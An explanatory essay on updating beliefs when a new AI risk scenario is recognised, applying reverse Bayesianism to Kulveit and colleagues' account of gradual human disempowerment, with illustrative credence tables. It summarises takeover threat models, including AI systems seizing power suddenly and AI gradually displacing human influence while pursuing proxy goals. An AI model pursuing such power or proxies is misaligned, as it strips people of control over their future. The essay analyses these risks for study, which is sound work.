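# Reverse Bayesianism and the recognition of gradual AI disempowerment as a risk pathway

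## Gradual disempowerment and the problem of a newly noticed possibility

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence often list the ways the future might go and assign each a credence, or degree of belief, so that the credences add up to 1. For years a typical short list held a sudden seizure of power by AI systems, some catastrophic misuse of AI by humans, and a future with neither. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and five co-authors published a paper describing how humanity could lose control of the future through many small handovers to AI, without any seizure of power. They called this gradual disempowerment. A reader who finds the idea both new and plausible has to add an entry to a list whose credences already sum to 1. Some of the old credences must fall, and it is not obvious which ones.

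Philosophers and economists use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider a possibility one had not considered before, as the reader has here, as distinct from learning that something is true. One much-discussed rule for it, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old credences unchanged. On a rival view, gradual disempowerment is a slower version of the old worry about AI takeover, so its credence should be taken only from the credence in takeover. The choice between them depends partly on what Kulveit and his co-authors claim and partly on how the reader drew up the original list of possibilities.

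### What Kulveit and colleagues claim

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper, examine three systems people depend on: the economy, culture and nation-states. These systems serve human interests tolerably well at present, which the paper attributes to two kinds of human influence. People steer the systems explicitly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems have also needed human labour and thought to function, which has kept them roughly in line with what people want even when nobody was steering. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces people in these roles.

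David Duvenaud, a co-author and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, explained the economic part of the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to work on global problems. Economists answer predictions of mass unemployment by arguing that there is always more useful work to do, and that there will always be some wage at which a human is worth hiring. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but expects it to fail in practice, because hiring a person costs more than the wage. People are slow and unreliable compared with a capable machine, and once machines do a job better, putting a human in charge of anything important will look as reckless as letting a child perform surgery. Competition would then push people out of work, even in a society where everybody would prefer to keep them employed.

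Human owners would still collect the profits, at least at first. Duvenaud compares them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who held the land and the political connections but missed most of the new wealth. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep even a small rent forever. He claims only that owners who don't produce or decide anything are vulnerable.

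Duvenaud argues that Western governments have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. A government that can get its growth from machines loses that reason to treat its citizens well. People without jobs would depend on state payments and have every incentive to campaign full time for larger ones, which would give the government a motive to exclude them from decisions. An automated army also removes a safeguard against coups, because a plotter no longer has to win over human soldiers.

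The cultural part, which Duvenaud credits to Kulveit, is harder to pin down. Customs and beliefs spread and compete. In the past, a group whose culture served it badly enough tended to die out or adopt its neighbours' ways. Duvenaud gives the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex, as an extreme example. Greater wealth and a single global culture have already weakened that check. AI systems could weaken it further by producing culture and sharing it among themselves largely without people, while people spend more and more of their time talking to machines.

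Kulveit and colleagues add that trouble in one system spreads to the others. Economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, and cultural shifts change how people buy and vote. Ordinarily a society might use its laws to correct its markets, or public opinion to correct its laws, but these remedies are much less useful when all three are drifting in the same direction.

None of this requires AI systems to seek power or to coordinate with one another. 80,000 Hours' problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* describes a possible sequence. A financial firm adopts AI that beats human traders, politicians win elections with AI advisers, and rivals copy them because it works. Later, a company's share price falls after its board overrules its AI, and officials discover that they do not understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. Signs that the systems are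 pursuing proxies for success that differ from what is good for people appear only after this. People might see the danger and still be unable to stop it. Duvenaud compares it to a world war that everyone can see coming and that efforts at prevention may even hasten. He places most of his hope in AI advisers that are faithful to their users, but doubts that governments would let citizens have advisers capable of organising an effective protest.

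Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as ending in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence. They count this loss as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survives, because it is permanent.

### No agreed probability

In their abstract, Kulveit and colleagues claim that the process "could" end this way, but they give no probability. Others have not supplied a usable estimate either. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 per cent, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in August 2025. But that figure covers every route to disaster, so it gives only an upper limit for this one.

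Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, treats gradual disempowerment as a new class of scenario, in contrast to sudden takeover, and argues that its probability is limited. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, interpret it and organise against it, and he thinks a forecast without such resistance is too smooth to be credible. This is a fair reason to hold a modest credence in the scenarios but a poor reason to hold none, because his claim that they are unlikely to unfold exactly as described would apply to almost any detailed forecast. Duvenaud does allow for resistance, at least in the interview, where he describes jobless citizens as activists and expects governments to respond by marginalising them.

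*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, questions whether the idea needs its own entry in a list of AI risks. Its author thinks the most convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) or end with power in the hands of a few humans, and values the idea mainly as a way of looking at those dangers. A reader who agrees might classify every plausible version as takeover or misuse and add nothing to the list. The difficulty discussed below arises mostly for readers who disagree and think that some of the futures Kulveit and colleagues describe fall outside everything they had considered.

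### Why conditionalisation does not help

The standard rule for revising credences is conditionalisation. When a person learns that some proposition A is true, the new credence in any proposition B should equal the old credence in B given A:

P_A(B) = P(B | A) = P(A & B) / P(A), provided P(A) > 0.

Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* splits the rule into two parts. Certainty means the person becomes sure of A, so P_A(A) = 1. Rigidity means credences given A stay the same, so P_A(B | A) = P(B | A). Together, they mean the person rules out every possibility in which A is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1.

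Their example is a trip to the cinema. You know that the cinema shows one foreign film each evening. You expect it to be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. Suppose you think German is twice as likely as French and the two genres are equally likely in either language. (The genre odds are added here for the arithmetic.) Then your credence is 1/6 for each genre of French film and 1/3 for each genre of German film. If a friend tells you that tonight's film is a comedy, you rule out the thrillers and double your remaining credences, to 1/3 for the French comedy and 2/3 for the German one.

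Repeating this will never give you a positive credence that the film is a drama. Drama was not among the four possibilities, so there is no old P(A & B) to put into the formula. Setting it to zero does not help, since zero divided by any positive number is zero. A more flexible version of the rule, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, covers evidence that makes a proposition more probable without making it certain, but it too only moves credence among possibilities already under consideration.

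A reader of Kulveit and colleagues who had never thought of gradual disempowerment is in the same position. They cannot treat the paper as ordinary evidence by conditioning on the fact that six researchers have made this argument. To do so, they would need an earlier credence in gradual disempowerment given that such a paper appears, and they have none. Steele and Stefánsson describe awareness growth in general as a revision of the possibility space itself, whereas conditionalisation takes that space as given.

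### Expansion and refinement

Steele and Stefánsson use a cinema example to distinguish two ways awareness can grow. One is refinement, in which you draw finer distinctions within the possibilities you already considered. Suppose it occurs to you that your French and German are poor, so your enjoyment will depend on whether the film's language is difficult or easy. Each of the four possibilities then splits in two, making eight. The French thriller, for example, becomes a French thriller in difficult language and a French thriller in easy language. Refinement need not split every possibility, since if German had no easy register, only the French films would divide.

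Suppose instead that you realise the film could be a drama. You now have six possibilities, the original four plus a French drama and a German drama. The original four are unchanged, but you had wrongly assumed that the film must be a thriller or a comedy. This kind of growth, which adds a possibility incompatible with all those considered before, is called expansion.

Steele and Stefánsson define this contrast formally. They describe a person's awareness by a set of basic propositions, such as "French" or "thriller", and build each possibility by saying which of them are true. A possibility's length is the number of propositions true in it, so "French and thriller" has length two. In a pure refinement, the number of possibilities rises and at least some become longer, as when "French and thriller" becomes "French and thriller and difficult", which has length three. In a pure expansion, the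 number rises but none becomes longer, as when the person becomes aware of "French and drama", which also has length two. Awareness can be refined and expanded at once, for instance when a person notices dramas and language difficulty at the same time.

Whether gradual disempowerment expands or refines a reader's list of possibilities depends on what was already on it. If the only entries were "AI catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe", it refines the first, because it is one way for a catastrophe to happen. It is also a refinement for someone who used "AI takeover" loosely, to mean any future in which machines end up in charge. But if the list had one entry for a sudden takeover and another for misuse or war, gradual disempowerment fits neither and expands the list.

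A more cautious reader might have kept a catch-all on the list, such as "some other AI catastrophe", for whatever they had failed to imagine. Gradual disempowerment would then be a more specific case of the catch-all, and the growth in awareness would again look like refinement. Several philosophers model all awareness growth this way. Steele and Stefánsson are sceptical. They argue that to define "everything else", a person would need some grip on the full set of possibilities, part of which, by assumption, they cannot articulate. They accept that people may hold credences in such vague propositions, and deny only that rationality has been shown to require it. That seems to fit readers of AI forecasts, only some of whom had a catch-all. Earlier writers had also described slow losses of control, so a well-read person in 2025 may have been more aware of the possibility than they felt.

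### The running example

To compare the possible answers it helps to have one set of numbers. They are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic, and come from no survey or forecast. Before reading Kulveit and colleagues, the reader has three entries and regards them as covering everything:

| Future | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 0.10 | to be settled |
| Misuse or war | 0.05 | to be settled |
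| Gradual disempowerment | not considered | 0.05 |
| No AI catastrophe | 0.85 | to be settled |

The reader's total catastrophe credence is the sum of their credences in all the AI futures they count as existential catastrophes. It starts at 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. After considering the argument, they assign 0.05 to gradual disempowerment, a figure that is also stipulated.

The sum is meaningful only if the table's entries are mutually exclusive, but the possible futures overlap in ways the table leaves out. 80,000 Hours finds it difficult to separate gradual disempowerment from the risk of power-seeking AI. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a mixture in which people gradually lose touch with the state, much of the military is automated, and then something faster happens, such as a coup. He told 80,000 Hours that the point of the paper was that a similar loss could follow "even if there's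 no fast loss of control". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, likewise presents the gradual path as what to expect "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first", assuming that AI systems do as their users and developers intend.

Both remarks suggest classifying mixed cases by whatever first ends human control. Suppose AI systems seize power when people have lost much of their influence over their economies and governments but could still regain it. That future counts as a sudden takeover, even though the gradual loss made the seizure easier. If the loss was already irreversible before the seizure, the future counts as gradual disempowerment.

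Human control here means influence by people in general, so a coup in which a small group uses AI to seize power permanently counts as misuse or war, even though some people remain in charge. A slower concentration of power among a few humans is harder to classify, and the essay mentioned above gives some reason to think it is common. The example excludes it from the gradual disempowerment entry, which covers only futures in which AI has replaced people step by step and humans as a whole have lost their influence.

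"No AI catastrophe" also needs a stipulation. If the reader had used that label for any future without a dramatic event, the 0.85 would already have included gradual disempowerment. In the example, the reader meant it literally, as a future in which AI causes no existential catastrophe, but had not noticed that such a catastrophe could happen without a takeover, misuse or war. Since the entries are understood this way and include no catch-all, adding gradual disempowerment is a pure expansion.

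The reader's credences in the three old entries must now fall by a combined 0.05. If the whole amount comes from sudden takeover and misuse or war, the reader's total credence in catastrophe stays at 0.15. If it all comes from "no AI catastrophe", the total rises to 0.20. Any other division of the loss puts the total between those two figures.

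## Proportional shrinkage, the reverse Bayesian answer

Reverse Bayesianism fills all three blanks in the table with a single multiplication. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed the rule, and Steele and Stefánsson state it in a general form. Let P stand for the person's credences before their awareness grows and P+ for their credences afterwards. Then for any two old possibilities A and B that exclude each other and had positive credence,

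P(A) / P(B) = P+(A) / P+(B).

The reader of Kulveit and colleagues thought sudden takeover was twice as likely as misuse or war, and "no AI catastrophe" was seventeen times as likely as misuse or war. Under reverse Bayesianism, both ratios stay the same when the reader adds gradual disempowerment as a possible outcome.

### From ratios to numbers

If no ratio changes, the reader must have multiplied every old credence by the same number, k. The old credences summed to 1, so they now sum to k. Gradual disempowerment takes a credence of g, and everything together has to sum to 1, which makes k equal to 1 − g. So in an expansion, for any old possibility A,

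P+(A) = (1 − g) P(A).

In the running example g is 0.05, so each old credence shrinks to 95 per cent of its former size:

| Future | Credence before | Calculation | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 0.10 | 0.95 × 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Misuse or war | 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Gradual disempowerment | not considered | stipulated | 0.05 |
| No AI catastrophe | 0.85 | 0.95 × 0.85 | 0.8075 |
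| Total catastrophe credence | 0.15 | 0.095 + 0.0475 + 0.05 | 0.1925 |

The total credence in catastrophe rises from 0.15 to 0.1925. If D is the old total and g is the new entry's credence, the new total is (1 − g)D + g, so the increase is g(1 − D), or 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425. Credence in "no AI catastrophe" falls by the same amount. The fall accounts for 85 per cent of the new entry's credence only because "no AI catastrophe" held 85 per cent of the old credence.

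The same discovery therefore moves an optimist much further than a pessimist. Someone who began with a total of 0.01 and gives gradual disempowerment 0.05 ends at 0.0595, almost six times their starting total. Someone who began at 0.80 and gives it the same 0.05 ends at 0.81.

The odds of "AI catastrophe" against "no AI catastrophe" rise from 0.15 : 0.85 to 0.1925 : 0.8075 because the category, which contained only takeover and misuse before, now includes the new entry. This is consistent with the rule, which preserves the odds among the old entries. Takeover and misuse now have 0.1425 between them, and 0.1425 : 0.8075 is the same ratio as 0.15 : 0.85. For a similar reason, Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule to basic propositions and exclude negations. If it also had to preserve the odds of takeover against "not takeover", takeover would have to stay at 0.10 whatever the reader discovered.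 The same would be true of every other old entry, which would leave no credence for the new one.

The old credences are the Bayesian update of the new ones, as Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*. This is why the approach is called "reverse". Suppose the reader later becomes certain that gradual disempowerment will not happen, and learns nothing else. Conditionalisation requires them to delete that entry and divide the remaining credences by 0.95, which brings back 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85.

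This check is part of the case for the rule. If the reader had instead taken the whole 0.05 from sudden takeover, ruling out gradual disempowerment would leave them with a credence of about 0.053 in takeover and about 0.105 in catastrophe overall. They would be less worried about AI after considering and dismissing a new danger than before they had heard of it. That seems wrong unless they also learned something about takeover from the argument for gradual disempowerment, or their original credence in takeover already covered gradual disempowerment.

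### The argument from choice

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from people's preferences. In their model, a person chooses between acts, and a state specifies which consequence each act would have. Two acts and two consequences give four states. If the person discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, the original four and five new ones, and no new state is compatible with an old one. Their example is Columbus, who could consider that he might drown, turn back or reach India, but not that he might discover a new continent.

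Karni and Vierø give the same treatment to possibilities that a person could conceive of but thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. People already knew about the bowls and the fever, and later discovered the link between them. In the model, learning of such a link raises the credence in a state from zero to a positive value, and the credences in the other states shrink in proportion. So someone who had met the idea of a slow loss of control years ago but given it zero credence should end up with the same credences as someone who had never heard of it.

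At any one level of awareness, the person in the model obeys the usual axioms of expected utility theory. For instance, they can rank any two acts, and their rankings are transitive. A further axiom, awareness consistency, connects their preferences before and after a discovery. If two acts have identical results in every new state, and so can differ only in the old ones, the person must rank them as they did before the discovery.

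Suppose a donor shares the reader's original credences, regards all the catastrophes as equally bad, and can fund one of two projects. One would prevent 1 in 100 sudden takeovers, and the other would prevent 2 in 100 cases of misuse or war. The donor is indifferent because each project would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 (0.01 × 0.10 and 0.02 × 0.05). The donor then reads about gradual disempowerment and sees that neither project would affect it. Awareness consistency requires the donor to remain indifferent, which is possible only if takeover is still exactly twice as likely as misuse or war.

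Karni and Vierø's proof has the same structure. When two acts agree on the new states, the terms for those states cancel, so the person's new ranking of the acts depends only on the old states. In their framework, only one probability distribution is compatible with a full set of rankings. The new credences in the old states, rescaled to sum to 1, must therefore equal the old credences.

The original theory also had an axiom of invariant risk preferences, which says that a discovery must not change a person's attitude to known gambles. The economists Dominiak and Tserenjigmid later showed that this axiom was redundant. The result also holds without expected utility theory, which people systematically violate in experiments. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, assume only that a person has a single set of probabilities and judges each act by the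 lottery it amounts to. They replace awareness consistency with a weaker condition about comparing a bet on some old state with a lottery of known odds. If the reader was indifferent between a bet on takeover and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of the same prize, they must remain indifferent, provided that both pay out identically if the new possibility comes true. This weaker condition is still enough to preserve the ratios between the old probabilities.

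Karni and Vierø compare awareness consistency to the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore the respects in which their options agree. That principle is attractive, but it governs preferences held at one time. Awareness consistency compares preferences before and after a discovery, so it assumes that the discovery gives no reason to reconsider the old states. Their theorem shows that, given the other axioms, the condition on preferences and the condition on ratios are equivalent, so anyone with a reason to reject one will also reject the other. The philosopher Anna Mahtani, like Steele and Stefánsson, has constructed cases meant to supply such a reason. The derivation does clarify what departing from the rule requires. A donor who switches projects after reading Kulveit and colleagues has to explain what they learned about takeover or misuse,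 since the new danger bears equally on both projects.

### Conservative belief change

Philosophers have reached the same rule by thinking about belief directly. Bayesians generally hold that new information should change a person's credences no more than it has to. In ordinary learning, the rigidity half of conditionalisation limits the change in this way. Richard Bradley, in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), extends the idea to awareness growth. As Steele and Stefánsson quote him, a person's new credences in the old possibilities, conditional on one of them being true, should equal their old unconditional credences. If the truth is one of the three futures the reader had listed, the chance that it is a sudden takeover should still be 0.10.

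Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, defend a version of proportional shrinkage for scientific hypotheses. When a theory arrives that nobody had considered, the standard framework seems to force scientists to start over. To preserve the comparisons scientists have already made, Wenmackers and Romeijn propose, by analogy with Bayes' rule, that the earlier theories should keep their probabilities relative to one another.

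They illustrate this with a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about 3 in 10,000 for a careless one, so if she began with equal credences, she now thinks carelessness is more than three million times as likely. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she gives all three hypotheses equal starting credences, contamination becomes more than three thousand times as likely as a careless kitchen. Almost all her credence moves to contamination, but the ratio between her credences in a careless and a careful kitchen stays the same.

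The inspector was badly wrong about the restaurant, but she made no mistake in comparing the two kitchen hypotheses and has no reason to redo the comparison. Likewise, a reader might decide that gradual disempowerment is the most likely future and still have been right that takeover was twice as likely as misuse.

Wenmackers and Romeijn also give the inspector a catch-all hypothesis, from which new theories are drawn. They decline to put a number on it, so every credence they report is conditional on the truth being among the named hypotheses. The 0.10 can also be read this way. Suppose, for illustration, that the reader had reserved 0.20 for futures missing from the list. Their unconditional credence in takeover was then 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. Gradual disempowerment takes its credence from the reserve and leaves the 0.08 unchanged. But the named futures now cover about 0.842 of the reader's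 credence instead of 0.80, so takeover's share of the list shrinks proportionally, from 0.10 to about 0.095.

A reader who accepts this picture can say how likely takeover is if the list is complete, but cannot state a total credence in catastrophe without assuming that it is. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation. Karni and Vierø (2016) go further and model people who hold beliefs about how likely they are to discover consequences they cannot now imagine. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, a later article in the *Review of Symbolic Logic*, proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal loses the classical Bayesian guarantee of merging with the true hypothesis, and offers a repair. This matters a great deal to a statistician who will keep adding hypotheses as data arrive, but much less to someone adding one entry to a list of possible outcomes of a one-time event.

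The rule is appealing in all these versions because nobody has to say which old belief was wrong. The reader left something out of the list, so the correction applies to the whole list. Reducing one entry by more than its share would require a reason to single it out, and the existence of a fourth future alone is not such a reason. The rule also saves work, because the reader can keep the comparisons they have already made. Karni and Vierø quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who complained that consumer theory had to discard everything known about a shopper's tastes whenever a new product came on sale, and called such a theory "a remarkably empty one". Similarly, a person who has spent years comparing takeover with misuse would lose that work if they had to begin again with each new scenario. With proportional shrinkage, the comparison carries over however many scenarios follow. If the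 reader later discovers a fifth future and gives it a credence of 0.02, they multiply all four existing credences by 0.98, and takeover is still twice as likely as misuse.

### Why refinement gives a different answer

So far I have assumed an expansion. Karni and Vierø have a second theorem for refinements, which in their framework happen when the person discovers a new act. With two consequences, going from two acts to three turns four states into eight. Each old state becomes a pair, since the new act could have either consequence. The rule now keeps the pairs' credences in the same ratios to one another as the old states' credences. Because the pairs cover every possibility, as the old states did, their credences also sum to 1. The multiplier is therefore 1, and each pair has the same credence as the state it came from.

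Steele and Stefánsson's formulation, which they call awareness rigidity, shows why one principle gives two results. It requires that a person's credences, conditional on the truth being among the old possibilities, stay what they were. The person used to be certain that this condition held. In an expansion, their credence in it falls to 1 − g, so their credence in each old possibility is multiplied by 1 − g. In a refinement, they are still certain of it, so nothing shrinks.

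A second reader might start with the same three numbers but use "AI takeover" in a loose sense that already covers gradual disempowerment. Under reverse Bayesianism, this reader should keep 0.10 for the entry as a whole, so if they give 0.05 to the gradual version, 0.05 remains for the sudden one.

| Future | Before | After, as an expansion | After, as a refinement of "AI takeover" |
|---|---|---|---|
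| Sudden takeover | 0.10 (in the second reader's case, any takeover) | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Gradual disempowerment | no entry of its own | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Misuse or war | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| No AI catastrophe | 0.85 | 0.8075 | 0.85 |
| Total catastrophe credence | 0.15 | 0.1925 | 0.15 |

The last column shows the result of taking the new credence from takeover alone, which reverse Bayesianism requires in this case. Two people can therefore agree on the rule and still disagree about whether their total should rise, because they meant different things by a word.

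The choice of label changes the probability of catastrophe by more than four percentage points. This may seem arbitrary, but the rule can be defended because the two readers started with different beliefs. Only one had given any credence to machines gaining control slowly, even if they had never pictured how. But people seldom know which of these readers they are. Someone who put takeover at 0.10 in 2024 may never have asked themselves whether a slow version would count.

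The refinement reading also limits the gradual version to at most the 0.10 probability that the old entry held. A reader who comes to think gradual disempowerment is likelier than that has to raise the entry's probability, which breaks the ratios the rule preserves, while in an expansion g can be anything below 1.

Some people form a view about AI catastrophe as a whole, perhaps from a general sense of how dangerous new technologies are, and divide it among scenarios only when asked. For them, gradual disempowerment is another way the same catastrophe could happen, so the rule keeps their total at 0.15. The rule does not determine how much to cut takeover and misuse, unless they also regard those two as old possibilities whose ratio must be preserved. If they do, takeover and misuse share the 0.10 left after gradual disempowerment in the ratio 2 : 1. Other people estimate each scenario and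 add up the results. The reader in the running example does this, which is why their total rises.

### What the rule leaves open

Karni and Vierø say that their theory does not predict the probability of a newly discovered event. If the reader assigns gradual disempowerment a probability g of 0.01, the expansion formula gives a total catastrophe credence of 0.1585. If g is 0.20, the total is 0.32. These totals differ by more than the totals from any two ways of distributing the loss when g is 0.05, so the choice of g, which the rule leaves open, can affect the result more than how the rule distributes the loss.

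Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism has a similar gap, since it specifies how to move from a prior to a posterior but not what the prior should be. Their theory leaves open how probable a person will consider a new possibility after becoming aware of it, which one could in principle find out by asking the person to choose between bets. The comparison is fair, but a reader deciding how seriously to take Kulveit and colleagues will still have to rely on the argument about economies, culture and states.

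To help determine the new credences, Chakravarty and colleagues add an assumption called act independence, under which the consequences of different acts are statistically independent. Whether fracking for gas contaminates groundwater, they suggest, probably has nothing to do with whether imported liquefied gas catches fire. Given independence and the chance that each act produces the new consequence, one can calculate the credence of every new state. The assumption helps only when the new credence has to be spread over several states, so it adds nothing in the running example, where there is only one new entry and g already determines its credence.

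That would happen if the reader were comparing two policies, say rapid and restrained automation of the economy. A state would then specify what each policy would lead to. Suppose the reader gives gradual disempowerment a 6 per cent chance under the rapid policy and 2 per cent under the restrained one (both figures are invented). Under independence, the chance that both policies would lead to disempowerment is 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.0012, and the chance that at least one would is 1 − (0.94 × 0.98) = 0.0788. The probability of each old state is therefore multiplied by 0.9212.

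But independence is implausible here. If even restrained automation would make people lose their influence, rapid automation almost certainly would too. On that view, the chance that both lead to disempowerment is close to 0.02 and the chance that at least one does is close to 0.06, so the old states shrink by a factor of about 0.94 instead. Chakravarty and colleagues recognise that acts are often related, as with catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, where both risks depend on how common the virus is. They show that in such cases the person also needs to know how strongly the outcomes are correlated. When a new consequence could follow from several acts, the person needs the joint probability that it does. This limits the rule's use in AI policy, because someone who already had this information would have little need for it.

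Karni and Vierø's original theory was also limited by the assumption that a discovery never rules out anything a person previously thought possible. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) drops this assumption. In its example, an injured athlete thinks a painkiller gives him an even chance of competing next month, then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. Taking it might end his career, a consequence he had not considered, and would certainly keep him out next month while he recovered from the addiction. The discovery has therefore added one possibility and eliminated another. The revised axiom preserves the ratios of probabilities only among states that the person thinks possible both before and after the discovery.

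The parallel in the running example would be a reader who concludes that AI systems will never seize power abruptly, because people will have handed it over before a seizure could be worthwhile. The reader's credence in sudden takeover drops to zero. Misuse or war and "no AI catastrophe" keep their 1 : 17 ratio and share the remaining 0.95, so they get about 0.053 and 0.897. The total catastrophe credence falls from 0.15 to about 0.103, even though the reader has added a new path to catastrophe.

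Karni and colleagues note that one could reach the same credences in two steps, first expanding the list in proportion and then conditionalising on the eliminated state being false. The two routes differ only if the person has to act between the steps. An athlete who knows that the drug might end his career, but has not yet realised that it will also keep him out next month, might still take it.

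The revised rule therefore either eliminates an old possibility or preserves its probability relative to the other surviving old possibilities. Karni and colleagues argue that evidence which doesn't falsify a hypothesis can at most support one, so unless a hypothesis is falsified, it is reasonable to keep relative beliefs unchanged. This is hard to accept as a general view of evidence, since ordinary Bayesian learning often makes a hypothesis less likely without refuting it. A reader might finish Kulveit and colleagues' paper thinking that sudden takeover is still possible but less likely than before relative to misuse or war. Neither version of the rule allows awareness growth alone to produce that change.

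## Targeted transfer, or taking the credence from one category

A discovery should sometimes lower one old credence and leave another unchanged. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates this with a coin example and pairs it with one about a singer in a shower, where proportional shrinkage works well. The two examples have the same form, so a rule that uses only the old credences will get at least one of them wrong.

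### The other tenant and the other tails

You are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. Someone is singing in the shower. You have only thought of those two people and can't tell whose voice it is, so you give LANDLORD and BOB a credence of 0.5 each. Your credence in TENANT, the proposition that the singer is a tenant, is also 0.5, because Bob is the only tenant you have thought of. Then it occurs to you that a second tenant might live there.

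Mahtani thinks your credences in LANDLORD and BOB should fall equally to make room for the new possibility, OTHER. Suppose you think there is a 60 per cent chance that a second tenant exists, and that everyone who lives in the flat is equally likely to be singing. OTHER then gets a third of 0.6, or 0.2, and LANDLORD and BOB get 0.4 each. Your credence in TENANT rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which seems right because there may be more tenants than you thought, but there is still only one landlord.

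In the other example, someone is about to toss a ten pence coin that you know is fair. You give 0.5 to HEADS and 0.5 to TAILS. You believe that the tails side of these coins always shows a lion, so you also give 0.5 to LION. You then become aware that some ten pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If you think there is a 40 per cent chance that this is one of them, STONEHENGE gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and LION drops to 0.3. HEADS stays at 0.5, since the design on the back of a fair coin doesn't affect how it lands.

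| | First old possibility | Second old possibility | New possibility | Broader category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other Tenant, before | LANDLORD 0.5 | BOB 0.5 | not considered | TENANT 0.5 |
| Other Tenant, after | LANDLORD 0.4 | BOB 0.4 | OTHER 0.2 | TENANT 0.6 |
| Other Tails, before | HEADS 0.5 | LION 0.5 | not considered | TAILS 0.5 |
| Other Tails, after | HEADS 0.5 | LION 0.3 | STONEHENGE 0.2 | TAILS 0.5 |

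Richard Bradley applies reverse Bayesianism to every pair of old propositions, and on that reading the tenant example is a direct counterexample. BOB and TENANT began with equal credences, so they must stay equal. But OTHER would make TENANT true and BOB false, so its credence must be zero. It can't start at zero and rise later, because conditionalisation never raises a credence of zero. Exempting overlapping pairs, such as BOB and TENANT, doesn't help. LANDLORD and TENANT exclude each other and cover every possibility, so both must stay at 0.5. BOB must match LANDLORD, which again leaves no credence for OTHER.

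Steele and Stefánsson would keep the rule only for pairs of propositions to which the discovery is evidentially irrelevant, meaning that it gives no reason to favour one over the other. Mahtani quotes a definition from their manuscript, under which a pair qualifies if both propositions are incompatible with the new possibility, or if the ratio of the credences in them stays the same supposing the new possibility is true. LANDLORD and BOB are both incompatible with OTHER, so their ratio must stay the same. LANDLORD and TENANT don't qualify, so their ratio may change. The rule then permits credences of 0.5 − k in LANDLORD, 0.5 − k in BOB and 2k in OTHER. Setting k = 0.1 gives the numbers in the table.

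This restriction gives the wrong answer in the coin example. HEADS and LION are both incompatible with STONEHENGE, so the restriction requires them to keep their ratio, and any positive credence in STONEHENGE lowers the credence in HEADS below 0.5. Mahtani sees no formal restriction that would give the right answer in both examples. But Steele and Stefánsson designed their account for expansions and refinements that come one at a time, and each of these examples combines the two. For instance, noticing a second tenant refines the pair LANDLORD and TENANT and expands the pair LANDLORD and BOB.

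The coin also weakens one argument for proportional shrinkage, which is that ruling out the new possibility brings back the old credences. If somebody looks at the coin after the toss and tells you only that it isn't showing Stonehenge, conditionalisation raises HEADS to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Your credence shouldn't return to 0.5, because you have learned that one of the ways to land tails did not happen. If you learn instead that this particular coin has a lion on the back, you return to 0.5 and 0.5. Learning that the new possibility did not happen is therefore different from learning that it never could have. The reader who took 0.05 from sudden takeover seemed oddly relaxed about it after dismissing gradual disempowerment, with a credence of about 0.053. That figure is right if they somehow learned that gradual disempowerment will not happen. If they concluded that the argument for it was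 mistaken, they could go back to 0.10.

### Is "AI catastrophe" like TENANT or TAILS?

Before reading Kulveit and colleagues, the reader in the running example took "AI catastrophe" and "takeover or misuse" to be equivalent and gave each a credence of 0.15. Gradual disempowerment separates the two, as the second tenant separates TENANT from BOB. If "AI catastrophe" is like TAILS, its credence stays at 0.15, and the credence for gradual disempowerment comes out of takeover and misuse. If it is like TENANT, proportional shrinkage applies, and the credence in "AI catastrophe" rises to 0.1925.

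Your credence in TAILS stays at 0.5 because your reasons for it concern the coin as a whole, while your credence in TENANT rises because you set it by counting people. The coin is therefore the better comparison for readers who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe as a whole, and the flat is better for readers who add up separate dangers.

Readers who don't know which of these they did can imagine never having thought of one of the old categories, such as misuse or war. If their total would then have been 0.10, they were adding up separate dangers, and if it would still have been 0.15, they were estimating the total risk directly.

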